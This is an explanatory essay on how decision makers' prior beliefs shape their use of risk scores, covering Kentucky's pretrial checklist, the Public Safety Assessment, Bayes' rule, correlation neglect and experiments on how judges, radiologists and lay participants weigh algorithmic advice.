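# How people's existing beliefs shape their use of risk scores

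## What risk scores are and what beliefs their readers already hold

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely an unwanted event is. It is calculated from facts about a person by a fixed procedure. In criminal courts the event is usually a missed court date or a new arrest, while child welfare agencies use similar scores to estimate the chance that a child will come to harm. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). An official normally still makes the decision, and has usually formed some view of the case, and of similar cases, before looking at the score. The score's effect on the decision depends partly on those earlier views. Most of the research on this comes from two kinds of court hearing.

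### Two hearings

A bail hearing, or first appearance, takes place soon after an arrest. No court has yet convicted the defendant, and the judge decides whether to release them until the case ends, and on what conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes these hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge there has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the defence lawyer mentions a job or family in town or the prosecutor adds something about the criminal record. The judge then accepts a signed promise to return or demands cash bail, which keeps people who cannot pay in jail. Judges ordinarily weigh the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, though New York law focuses only on missed court dates.

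Judges make some of these decisions without an ordinary hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied four Utah counties where judges work from a paper file, with no lawyers or defendant present. Kentucky judges usually decide over the phone, in a few minutes. The stakes are the same either way. McKay describes a Kentucky man, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges, who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

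At a sentencing hearing, which follows a conviction or guilty plea, the judge decides whether to send the person to jail or prison and for how long. The judge knows the offence and the criminal record, and often has a range of sentences from official guidelines. Virginia added risk scores to its guidelines for some nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that a low score there comes with a nonbinding suggestion to keep the person out of prison. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) lists Alabama, Colorado, Idaho and Oregon among the other states that use risk assessment at sentencing. Bail is supposed to be purely preventive, but a sentence is also a punishment, so judges have more reasons to set a prediction aside at sentencing.

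### Scoring a defendant in Kentucky

From 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, Kentucky used the same version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of twelve questions. The questions came from a statistical model that the state's pretrial agency fitted to its own court records. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reproduces the questions in full.

In an invented example, police have arrested Daniel Hale, aged 26, for shoplifting, a misdemeanour. He has lived in the same town for three years and works part-time in a warehouse. He has an earlier misdemeanour case still open, in which he missed a court date last year, and one older misdemeanour conviction.

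| Question | Points if yes | Points if no | Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and a year's residence in the area? | 0 | 2 | No: 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 | Yes: 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| New offence while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 | Yes: 7 |
| Active warrant for a missed court date, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case? | 2 | 0 | Yes: 2 |
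| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions? | 2 | 0 | Yes: 2 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Prior violent convictions? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 | No: 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| **Total** | | | **13** |

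A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Hale's total of 13 makes him a moderate risk, one point short of high. More than half of those points come from his open case. If it had ended the week before his arrest, he would have scored 6, which is still moderate. He also got two points for his address, although he has lived there for three years. The answer counted as yes only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's phone, could confirm the address and that the defendant had lived there for a year, and we can suppose the pretrial officer reached only three. One missed court date in a traffic case would have raised Hale's total to 14 and made him high risk.

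Pretrial officers told judges a defendant's risk level but not the points behind it, so judges were given the same level for a defendant with 6 points as for one with 13. They weren't told what probability each level represented either. As Albright points out, a judge could infer that a moderate-risk defendant was more likely to miss court or be rearrested than a low-risk one, but could not tell how likely either defendant was to do so.

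### The Public Safety Assessment

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions now use. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine inputs: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race, gender, jobs, addresses and drug use are not inputs, so Hale's warehouse work and his unreachable friends would no longer count.

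The PSA produces three separate results, each from a different subset of its inputs. Four inputs about pending charges, convictions and missed court dates produce a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear. Seven inputs, including age, produce another score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest. The prediction of a new violent arrest uses the current offence (with an extra item for people aged 20 or younger), pending charges and past convictions, and the judge sees it only as a flag that is present or absent. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from merging the three results into one score.

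None of the three includes a recommendation to the judge. Recommendations come from a separate formula, which each jurisdiction writes for itself. A matrix from the City of New Orleans combines the two six-point scores into one of five risk levels, each with its own advice on release and supervision, and a violence flag moves the defendant up a level. The early sites called this formula a Decision Making Framework, and it could recommend cash bail. Since 2018 the tool's sponsors have promoted a successor, the Release Conditions Matrix, which applies only once the judge has decided on release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises jurisdictions to leave detention and money bail out of the matrix and to avoid shading its boxes orange or red, because those colours can alarm judges needlessly. Studies of the PSA in Dane County and Utah tested the older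 framework.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

A recommendation is an action attached to a score, such as "release without money bail". It reflects a policy choice as well as a prediction. In June 2011, for example, a new Kentucky law recommended no money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and gave no recommendation for the rest, while the questions and points stayed the same. If Hale had been arrested in May, the judge would have been told that he was a moderate risk. If he had been arrested in July, the judge would also have been advised to release him without money bail. One more point would have put him above moderate risk, and the judge would then have received no recommendation.

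The legislature could have chosen a different cut-off. Albright calculates that 90 percent of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, whereas judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. A cut-off matching what judges already did would have covered scores below 4, but the state chose 14. Both cut-offs are compatible with the same predictions, so the difference between them measures how much more lenient the legislature wanted judges to be.

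A pretrial score estimates what will happen if the judge simply releases the defendant. It doesn't estimate what bail would change, so a high score by itself is not a reason to set bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues divide defendants into those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would offend either way, those bail would stop from offending, and those who would offend only if bail were set. A high score doesn't distinguish the defendants bail would stop from those it wouldn't.

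Officials make the final decision, and they override the recommendation when they depart from it. In Kentucky, a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough to do this. Because each jurisdiction chooses which scores lead to which recommendations, the number of overrides is a poor measure of disagreement about risk. Utah judges who had the PSA set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46 percent of all cases, and did the reverse in about 6 percent. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Dane County, the judge who had the PSA was more lenient than the recommendation in 17 percent of cases and harsher in 7 percent. The scores mean the same in both places, but the frameworks and the judges differ, and the override rates alone do not show which of these explains the difference.

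### What the reader brings

A prior belief is what the decision maker thought before seeing the score. Researchers use the term for quite different things, so it helps to sort them into five kinds.

The most immediate belief a judge holds is a view of the case at hand. Albright listened to eight sample calls that Kentucky's pretrial agency had put online. In them, the officer gave the judge the risk information along with the charges and a description of the incident, quoting the police report. A vivid report can settle a judge's mind within seconds. It may also contain information the score leaves out. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that someone charged with a first-degree violent offence, but with no criminal record, will score very low on the PSA. Few judges who have read the charge will already think the risk is very low.

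Judges also hold beliefs about how groups behave, such as young men, women, people of a certain race, or people without steady work. A judge can still learn or guess a defendant's race when the risk score doesn't use it. On the Kentucky phone calls, a defendant's name could suggest race, and between 2011 and 2013 the forms available to judges stated it. The state has since removed race from the forms.

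Readers also hold beliefs about how common the event is. A label like "moderate" ranks people without giving a rate, so the reader has to supply one. In the first year of data from Dane County, slightly under 30 percent of defendants missed a court date, about 28 percent had a new criminal charge or arrest recorded, and 6 percent had a violent one. A judge who thinks half of all defendants miss a court date will take "moderate" to mean a much higher risk than a judge who thinks one in ten do. The tool's promoters cannot always correct these beliefs. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, a score of 1 went with roughly 90 percent success, but a county that adopts it does not know its own rates until it has collected local data.

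Beliefs about the tool concern whether the score deserves attention, including how accurate it is, what information went into it, and whether it suits the charge. Some doubts about the tool are well founded. For example, when a defendant is charged with domestic violence, the PSA predicts any new arrest or any violent arrest, but it doesn't separately estimate the danger to the partner in that case. Judges may also have beliefs about who will be blamed if they follow a score and someone gets hurt.

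The last category is values, meaning what the judge thinks the decision is for and how bad each possible mistake would be. Values are "beliefs" only in a loose sense, but they belong in the list because, like the other beliefs, they are in place before the judge sees the score and lead judges to override it.

### Why values are not beliefs about risk

Albright sets out the bail decision as a comparison of expected costs, and the algebra shows where a prediction can have an effect and where it cannot. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant misses court or is rearrested if released without money bail, and *q* the chance that money bail leaves them in jail. Let *M* be the cost the judge attaches to misconduct after a lenient decision, and *D* the cost of detaining someone. The judge sets money bail when

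*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*.

Albright has damage to the judge's reputation in mind for both costs, but the inequality works equally well if they are moral ones.

Suppose *q* is one half, and two judges both set money bail for Hale against a recommendation to release him. Judge Allen puts Hale's risk at 30 percent and regards misconduct as twice as bad as detention, so the left side is 0.6*D*, which is more than 0.5*D*. Judge Brook regards the two harms as equal but puts the risk at 60 percent, which also gives 0.6*D*. The two overrides look identical in the court record. If both judges are then given a score they trust that puts the probability at 30 percent, Brook's left side falls to 0.3*D*, which is less than 0.5*D*, and she releases Hale. Allen already put the risk at 30 percent, so the score doesn't change his decision, and a more accurate tool wouldn't either. His decision would change only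 if he weighed the harms differently, or if a different recommendation shifted the blame for a bad outcome onto whoever wrote it.

Real judges rarely state their *M* and *D*. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores. The judges most likely thought that youth made people less blameworthy, regardless of how it affected their risk. In the published version (2024), Stevenson and Doleac describe such departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They are right to be cautious, because a judge who wrongly believed that young people seldom reoffend could make the same decisions.

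### Judges differ to begin with

This matters for defendants mainly because judges hold different prior views, as *Judicial Professional Background and Pretrial Detention Outcomes* (Oren and Topaz, 2025) shows. The study analysed 69,059 New York City arraignments, the city's version of the first appearance, handled by 188 judges between January 2020 and June 2023. A rotating calendar assigns judges to court sessions without regard to the defendants, so differences in outcomes between judges are unlikely to come from differences in their cases. The study counted a defendant as detained if the judge refused release or set any real amount of bail, whether or not the defendant later paid it.

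Judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were 3.9 percentage points more likely to order detention than judges with no background in either law enforcement or legal services for the poor. The comparison group detained 41 percent of defendants, so this is roughly a tenth more detentions. The former law enforcement judges were also 3.9 points more likely to set cash bail, and the amounts they set were about 32 percent higher. Former public defenders and other legal services lawyers did not differ detectably from the comparison group. Years spent in law enforcement made little difference, apart from a modest effect at twenty years or more. This suggests to Oren and Topaz that people inclined to severity go into prosecution, and that the job does not steadily make them harsher.

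These judges had some scores to work with. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) examines how the city's courts used a release assessment in 2021, 2022 and 2023, which covers most of the study period, but Oren and Topaz had no data on the assessment. The rotation partly addresses this problem, because judges of every background should have drawn a similar mix of defendants, and therefore of assessments. The gap has to come from the judges, but part of it may reflect how they used the assessment.

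The study cannot distinguish Judge Allen from Judge Brook. Former prosecutors may think defendants are more likely to disappear, or they may mind jailing them less. The gap in detention appeared in violent felony cases, but it was absent or too small to detect in the less serious cases where judges also had discretion. Oren and Topaz suspect that judges who used to work in law enforcement are especially wary of bad press when a release goes wrong, which would be a larger *M* in Albright's terms.

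## How a prior belief and a score combine

Two judges who start with different views of a defendant can both read a risk score correctly and still reach opposite decisions. Bayes' rule, the theorem that specifies how much evidence should change a belief, explains why. Researchers can also compare how people use a score with how they would use it if they followed the rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

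The arithmetic is simplest in odds. If a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of reoffending, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among people who reoffend, divided by how common it is among people who don't:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

Suppose a tool puts 30 percent of the people who go on to reoffend in its "high risk" group, but only 10 percent of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a "high" score is then 3. Judge Cole starts at 20 percent, so his odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of about 43 percent. Judge Dunn starts at 40 percent. Her odds rise from 0.67 to 2, or about 67 percent. If both judges set money bail whenever the risk is above 50 percent, Dunn sets it and Cole doesn't. (In Albright's inequality, 50 percent is the threshold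 for a judge who regards misconduct and detention as equally bad and thinks money bail has an even chance of keeping the defendant in jail.)

Both judges have used the score soundly. If one of them is wrong about this defendant, the error was already in that judge's starting estimate of 20 or 40 percent. Both estimates could be reasonable if Dunn had heard something about the case that Cole hadn't.

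The same score also changes a belief by a different number of percentage points depending on where the belief started. A score that triples the odds raises a belief of 2 percent to about 6 percent, and a belief of 90 percent to about 96 percent. People who are nearly certain, and have good reason to be, should hardly change their belief.

Some tools give a probability instead of a label. That probability already includes the general rate of reoffending, so a judge who wants to know how strong the tool's evidence is has to remove the general rate. If 20 percent of all defendants reoffend and the tool gives this defendant a 43 percent chance, it has raised the odds of reoffending from 0.25 to 0.75, again a factor of 3.

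### Weight of advice

Researchers often measure uptake, or how far a judgment moves towards the score, with a fraction called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first says 20 percent, sees a tool's estimate of 50 percent and settles on 29 percent, the judge has moved 9 of a possible 30 points, so the weight given to the tool's estimate is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it outright. To calculate it, researchers have to ask for the judge's first estimate before they show the score.

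The weight describes how far someone moved, but a higher or lower weight isn't necessarily sounder. When the tool gives a probability of 43 percent, Cole goes from 20 to 43 percent, a weight of 1. Dunn goes from 40 to 67 percent, although the advice was only 3 points above her first estimate, so her weight is more than 9. Her large move follows from Bayes' rule if her reasons for worry are separate from the tool's. She already thought this defendant riskier than average, the tool's score gives her a different reason to think so, and the two reasons together justify a higher estimate than either alone. Averaging the two numbers would make sense if they were both rough readings of the same facts.

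### Counting the record twice

In practice, a judge's prior belief and the score usually rest on some of the same facts. Kentucky's old checklist and the Public Safety Assessment both use past convictions and missed court dates, and judges usually hear about the record too. A judge who has already taken the record into account and then treats the score as new evidence counts the record twice.

Suppose the criminal record contributes a factor of 2 to the score's factor of 3, so the remaining items contribute a factor of 1.5. If Cole's 20 percent already reflects the record, his odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.375, or about 27 percent rather than 43. Dunn's estimate should rise only to 50 percent.

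Overlap can even reverse the direction in which a judge should adjust his estimate. If a defendant's record is again worth a factor of 2 but his other answers are favourable, the whole score might be worth only 1.5, which still suggests a higher risk. But Cole already knew about the record, so only the favourable answers are new to him, and they are worth 0.75. He should lower his estimate from 20 percent to about 16 percent, but if he takes the score at face value, he will raise it to 27 percent.

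Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when it makes advice harmful. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus the damage people do by combining it badly with what they already know. When the advice overlaps little with their knowledge, even people who double count gain from it. With more overlap, a weak tool makes them worse off than no tool, and only a considerably more accurate one makes up for the damage. When the overlap is very high, letting either the person or the tool decide alone is always better than combining the two. A checklist made up largely of the criminal record overlaps substantially with what a judge knows, but nobody can place a particular court in the model without measuring that overlap.

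*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that greater trust in the tool increases both what people gain from its new information and what they lose by double counting the old information. In some conditions, people who double count would do better to trust the tool less than its accuracy warrants, because the mistake would then do less harm.

### Too little weight, too much weight and misreading

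Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe people's departures from Bayes' rule with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. In logarithms, the rule adds the evidence to the prior, and Grether's version puts a weight on each:

log(odds after) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds before)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. If *b* is one half, a score worth a factor of 3 counts as a factor of only 1.7, and Cole ends up at 30 percent. If *b* is 2, the same score counts as a factor of 9, and he ends up at 69 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias when *b* is larger. Most other researchers use "automation bias" to mean following an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such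 evidence.

A person who only underweights advice adjusts their belief in the right direction, but not far enough. Any advice that changes their decision would also have changed a perfect reasoner's, so having the advice never makes their decision worse. A person who overweights advice can adjust too far and abandon a correct decision. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) may show this. In the study, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions about the emissions figures in company reports, and those with favourable attitudes to automation accepted more of the wrong suggestions. They may have overweighted the suggestions or not checked them, and an accepted error looks the same in both cases.

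Double counting differs from a wrong *b* because the person starts from the wrong likelihood ratio. People can also misread the evidence itself. Rabin and Schrag (1999) built the standard economic model of this error, which they call confirmatory bias, in *First Impressions Matter*. A person must decide which of two hypotheses is true and initially thinks they are equally likely. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the truth with probability *θ*, which is more than one half. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, they mistake a contrary signal for a supporting one with probability *q*. They never misread supporting signals, don't know about the bias, and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

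People in this model end up overconfident on average, because some of the evidence they remember as supporting their belief actually contradicted it. They can also become permanently convinced of something false. Suppose *θ* is 0.75, *q* is one half, and a person already leans the wrong way. A quarter of the signals support the error by chance, and the person misreads half of the rest, so 62.5 percent of all signals seem to support the error. More evidence then tends to strengthen the error, and about 13 percent of people end up certain of the wrong hypothesis, however many signals they receive. If *q* were below one third and *θ* were unchanged, everyone would eventually find the truth.

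A bail hearing leaves little time for a judge to get many signals about one defendant, so the long-run result is more relevant to beliefs that judges carry from case to case, such as how dangerous a certain kind of defendant is.

Rabin and Schrag distinguish misreading from two things that resemble it. One is to stop paying attention to evidence after reaching a firm view, which can be reasonable if examining more takes effort. The other is to use existing beliefs to interpret unclear evidence. A teacher can sensibly give a good student the benefit of the doubt on a muddled answer. The mistake is to then treat the resulting high grade as further evidence that the student is good. A judge could make the same mistake with a label like "moderate". If the police report has already convinced her that the defendant is dangerous, she may take "moderate" to mean the upper end of the range, and then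 feel that the score has confirmed her view.

Rabin and Schrag's best evidence is a 1983 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Paget Gross, in which 70 students judged a girl's reading level. Students who saw her in a poor neighbourhood placed her at grade 3.90 on average, while those who saw her in a well-off one placed her at 4.29. Other students saw one of the two neighbourhoods and then the same video of her answering questions, with mixed results. Their average ratings were 3.71 for the poor neighbourhood and 4.67 for the well-off one, so the same evidence widened the gap. Because the experimenters had created the different beliefs, the groups probably did not already differ in how they read such evidence. However, the girl's answers were ambiguous, and Rabin and Schrag expect people to misread clear results, such as those of a multiple-choice test, less. A judge should therefore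 find it harder to misread a risk score of "31 percent" than one of "moderate".

### Radiologists and an AI second opinion

These errors are hard to estimate in court, where judges don't record a probability before and after seeing the score. Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists instead, in a paper first released in 2023. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and mark on a slider how likely various abnormalities were. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, with symptoms and laboratory results, and whether they saw predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that uses only the X-ray. In one part of the experiment, each radiologist read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI predictions, at least two weeks apart. In another, radiologists read each case first without the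 predictions and then with them.

Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists had the AI's predictions, the distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but on average they became no more accurate. Having the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

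Gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out on average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a low probability of an abnormality. They became less accurate when the AI's probability was intermediate, or when they had already been confident that an abnormality was absent. A radiologist who followed Bayes' rule with correct beliefs about the AI would not become less accurate on any of these groups of cases, because extra information can always be ignored.

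Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the weights in Grether's formula from the radiologists who had read the same cases both ways. In the best-fitting model, *b*, the weight on the AI, was 0.26, and *d*, the weight on the radiologist's own view, was 0.88. This model also assumed that radiologists treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap. Underweighting alone could not explain why they got worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

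The overlap mattered most where it reversed the direction of the update, as with Cole's favourable answers. In 22.5 percent of assessments, someone who ignored the overlap would have changed their estimate in the opposite direction from someone who allowed for it. In these cases, the radiologists' average error rose by about 4 percentage points when they had the AI. In cases where ignoring the overlap still led to a change in the right direction, and one that was not too large, their average error fell by more than 9 points.

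These weights depend on the model. When the researchers assumed that radiologists allowed for the overlap, the estimated weight on the AI was 0.53, though that model fitted the data much less well. The estimates also assume that the radiologists' own probability reports capture whatever they and the AI had both detected in the image. Nobody has shown that judges use the same weights. If they did, Cole would go from 20 to 28 percent after a "high" score and Dunn from 40 to 48, and neither would set bail. Cole's 28 percent is almost exactly right if two thirds of the score's factor came from a record he already knew. Underweighting and double counting can nearly cancel each other out, so a judge whose response looks sound on average may be making both mistakes.

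Radiologists differed a good deal, and 48 percent of them improved with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for what explained the differences, using all 227 radiologists and a wider range of diagnoses. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. The extra gain was about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of closer match, the same size as the average gain across all radiologists. It was not statistically clear in several of Martin's alternative analyses. The direction makes sense, since people who misjudge how much they know will also misjudge when to defer to the AI.

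The weight people give to a tool can also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 percent by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the flags were reliable or had become less willing to overrule the AI.

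### When advice contradicts a confident belief

A newer experiment casts doubt on the idea that each person has one fixed weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, read an AI message saying either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then change their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. Like Kentucky's risk levels, the messages pointed in a direction without giving a probability.

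Participants left their answer alone 79 percent of the time. When they did change it, they made the largest changes where Bayes' rule justifies the smallest. People who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10 percent or lower, and then read "Over 21", went from an average of 2.5 percent to 32 percent. The AI gave that message for about 83 percent of the people who were over 21 and 30 percent of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.75, which should have raised their estimate only to about 7 percent. People who started just below 50 percent moved up by 8 points, when the same ratio would justify about 24. Both benchmarks assume that the AI's evidence is independent of what the participant saw in the photograph; if the two overlap, the justified changes would usually be smaller. Participants therefore gave the advice too much weight when they were sure of the opposite and too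 little when they were in doubt. One possible reason is that many people who gave very low estimates were less sure than those numbers suggest.

Half of the participants had learned how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about each age group. They changed their beliefs in much the same way as those who hadn't.

A simple rule fits the averages better than the weighted version of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the message agrees with the side of 50 percent they are already on, and move it a little over halfway to 50 percent if the message disagrees. Anyone who followed the rule strictly would never cross 50 percent because of the message. Some participants did cross, since the share of answers on the correct side rose from 62 to 66 percent, but that share would have reached 76 percent if participants had always followed the AI.

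Participants showed little sign of the misreading that Rabin and Schrag's model describes. In 98 percent of cases, they either kept their belief or moved it in the direction of the advice. However, "More likely Over 21" is hard to mistake for its opposite, and participants had little stake in a stranger's age. A score of "moderate" is easier to misread, and a judge who has already read a police report has more reason to misread it.

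### Unequal decisions at equal scores

The example of Cole and Dunn also applies to one judge assessing two defendants from different groups who have the same "high" score. Before seeing the scores, the judge estimates the risk at 20 percent for the first defendant and 40 percent for the second, and would release both without money bail. After seeing them, the judge raises the estimates to 43 and 67 percent and requires money bail only from the second defendant. A researcher comparing decisions with and without the tool would find a disparity only with the tool. The gap between the judge's estimates also grows, from 20 to 24 percentage points. Yet the judge tripled the odds for both defendants, so the second defendant's odds remain 2.7 times the first's.

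Whether the judge has been fair depends on where the 20 and the 40 percent came from. The difference may be justified if the second defendant had threatened a witness. If the difference came from a stereotype, the decision is biased, but teaching the judge to read scores properly would not remove the bias, because it was there before the score.

Unequal decisions at equal scores therefore don't by themselves show that a judge used the score in a biased way. The judge may have different information about the defendants, or a lower threshold for one of them. The tool may also predict better for one group, in which case the judge should give more weight to that group's scores. To show biased use, a researcher needs evidence that the judge gave equally informative scores different weight because of who the defendants were.

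Court records can rule out some of the alternatives. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares the misconduct rate among the defendants each bail judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release fewer people, the two rates should be the same. If she overrides it because she disagrees about who is risky, her rate will be lower if she predicts better than the algorithm and higher if she predicts worse. This separates her preferences from her skill at prediction, but it doesn't show what she believed about a particular defendant before she saw the score.

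## How experiments and court records measure the interaction

A court file records what the judge decided, and often the score, but not what the judge thought of the defendant beforehand. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants for that view or try to create it. In real courts, they have to look for similar defendants, only some of whom had a score when they came before a judge.

### Asking for an estimate before and after

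The most direct design asks for an estimate, shows the score and asks again. Suppose a participant, Ms Ellis, reads about an older and a younger defendant, each with a score that puts the chance of a new arrest at 60 percent. Before she sees the scores, she puts the older man's risk at 30 percent and the younger man's at 50. She might then respond in either of these ways:

| | Older defendant | Younger defendant |
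|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 30 | 50 |
| Score | 60 | 60 |
| Final estimate, equal uptake | 45 (weight 0.5) | 55 (weight 0.5) |
| Final estimate, unequal uptake | 39 (weight 0.3) | 57 (weight 0.7) |

With equal uptake, she moves halfway to the score for both men, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. With unequal uptake, she gives the score more than twice as much weight for the younger man, and the gap shrinks only to 18. If she believes that young men are dangerous, the unequal uptake could be selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

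Her final estimates alone would not show which had happened. If she had started at 18 and 54 percent and moved halfway to the score both times, she would also have ended at 39 and 57.

When the first estimate is close to the score, as Judge Dunn's was, even a small change can produce a very large weight. Researchers often drop such cases, which excludes people who agreed with the score from the start.

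Asking people for a first estimate may also affect their second. Someone who has just answered 30 percent may want to defend that number, or may take the second question as a hint to change it.

### Using a second group as the baseline

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, avoided the first question by dividing their participants at random. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant read about 25 defendants from a pool of 500 and estimated the chance that they would miss court or be rearrested. One group also saw a risk score and the other didn't. The average estimate of the group without scores shows roughly what the other group would have thought without them. Green and Chen defined the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as

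influence = (treated mean − control mean) ÷ (score − control mean)

If the control group estimates a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average, the treated group estimates it at 45 percent and the score is 60 percent, the influence is 0.5, because the treated group's average is halfway between the control group's average and the score. This is the same calculation as the weight of advice, but it uses the two groups' averages instead of one person's estimates before and after seeing the score.

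An influence of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the score, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. The measure is harder to interpret when people start on both sides of the score. Suppose two people would put a defendant's risk at 20 and 80 percent without seeing the score, so the control mean is 50, and the score is 60. If the person at 20 adopts the score and the person at 80 ignores it, their answers average 70 and the influence is 2. If the person at 80 adopts it and the person at 20 ignores it, their answers average 40 and the influence is −1. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants whose scores were within 5 points of the control mean. This prevents the most extreme values, but it would not have excluded this example, where the gap is 10 points.

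They also calculated the score's influence on each participant by comparing that person's answers with the control group's averages for the same defendants. With this measure, a participant's prior beliefs can look like the score's influence. Someone who is harsher than average and ignores every score will seem to have followed the high scores and resisted the low ones.

### What a first question does to later answers

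In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) compared the two designs in one experiment. They gave each of 531 Mechanical Turk workers 40 short descriptions of people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. For each description, participants estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years and answered yes or no to whether one had happened. They practised on the first 14, learning the true outcome each time. For the next 25, they saw estimates from a tool that the researchers had built from the same court records, which was right about two thirds of the time. About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the tool's estimate together with the description. The others answered both questions first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

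Fogliato and colleagues found that people ended up closer to a risk tool's estimate when they gave their own answer before seeing it. Participants who answered first started 18.8 points away from the estimate on average and ended 13.3 points away, while those who saw the estimate at once ended 16.1 points away. Psychologists would expect the reverse, because people tend to stay close to a number they see at the outset, an effect called anchoring. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the initial answers can serve as a baseline for both. Measured from that baseline, the tool brought people 5.5 points closer if they had already answered and only 2.7 points closer if they hadn't. If the researchers had only compared people's answers before and after seeing the estimate, they would have found an effect about twice as large as the one for people who saw it at once.

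Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants who had already given an answer felt free to accept the tool's answer, while the others wanted to show that they weren't just copying it. It's hard to know which group a judge resembles, because a judge who has read the police report may well have a view but usually hasn't written down a number and then been allowed to change it.

Whether participants gave a percentage or a yes-or-no answer mattered even more than the order. They gave the tool's estimate an average weight of 0.37, but changed their yes-or-no answers in only 10 percent of cases, and their agreement with the tool's implied answer rose from 62 to 65 percent. Participants' yes-or-no answers matched the tool's equally often in both groups. Researchers also cannot work out these answers from the percentages, because participants predicted an arrest for about a quarter of the people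 whose risk they had put below 50 percent, even though this reduced their expected pay.

### Changing the person, the source or the evidence

In these designs, researchers work with the beliefs people already have. In a vignette experiment, they try to trigger a belief by changing the description of the case. For example, researchers could write four versions of the file on Daniel Hale, the Kentucky shoplifting suspect, in which he is 26 or 46 and has a "low" or a "high" score, and give each participant one version at random. In real courts, age and score tend to be correlated, since tools such as the PSA use age as an input. In the experiment they vary independently, so researchers can see whether a "high" score has more effect when Hale is young.

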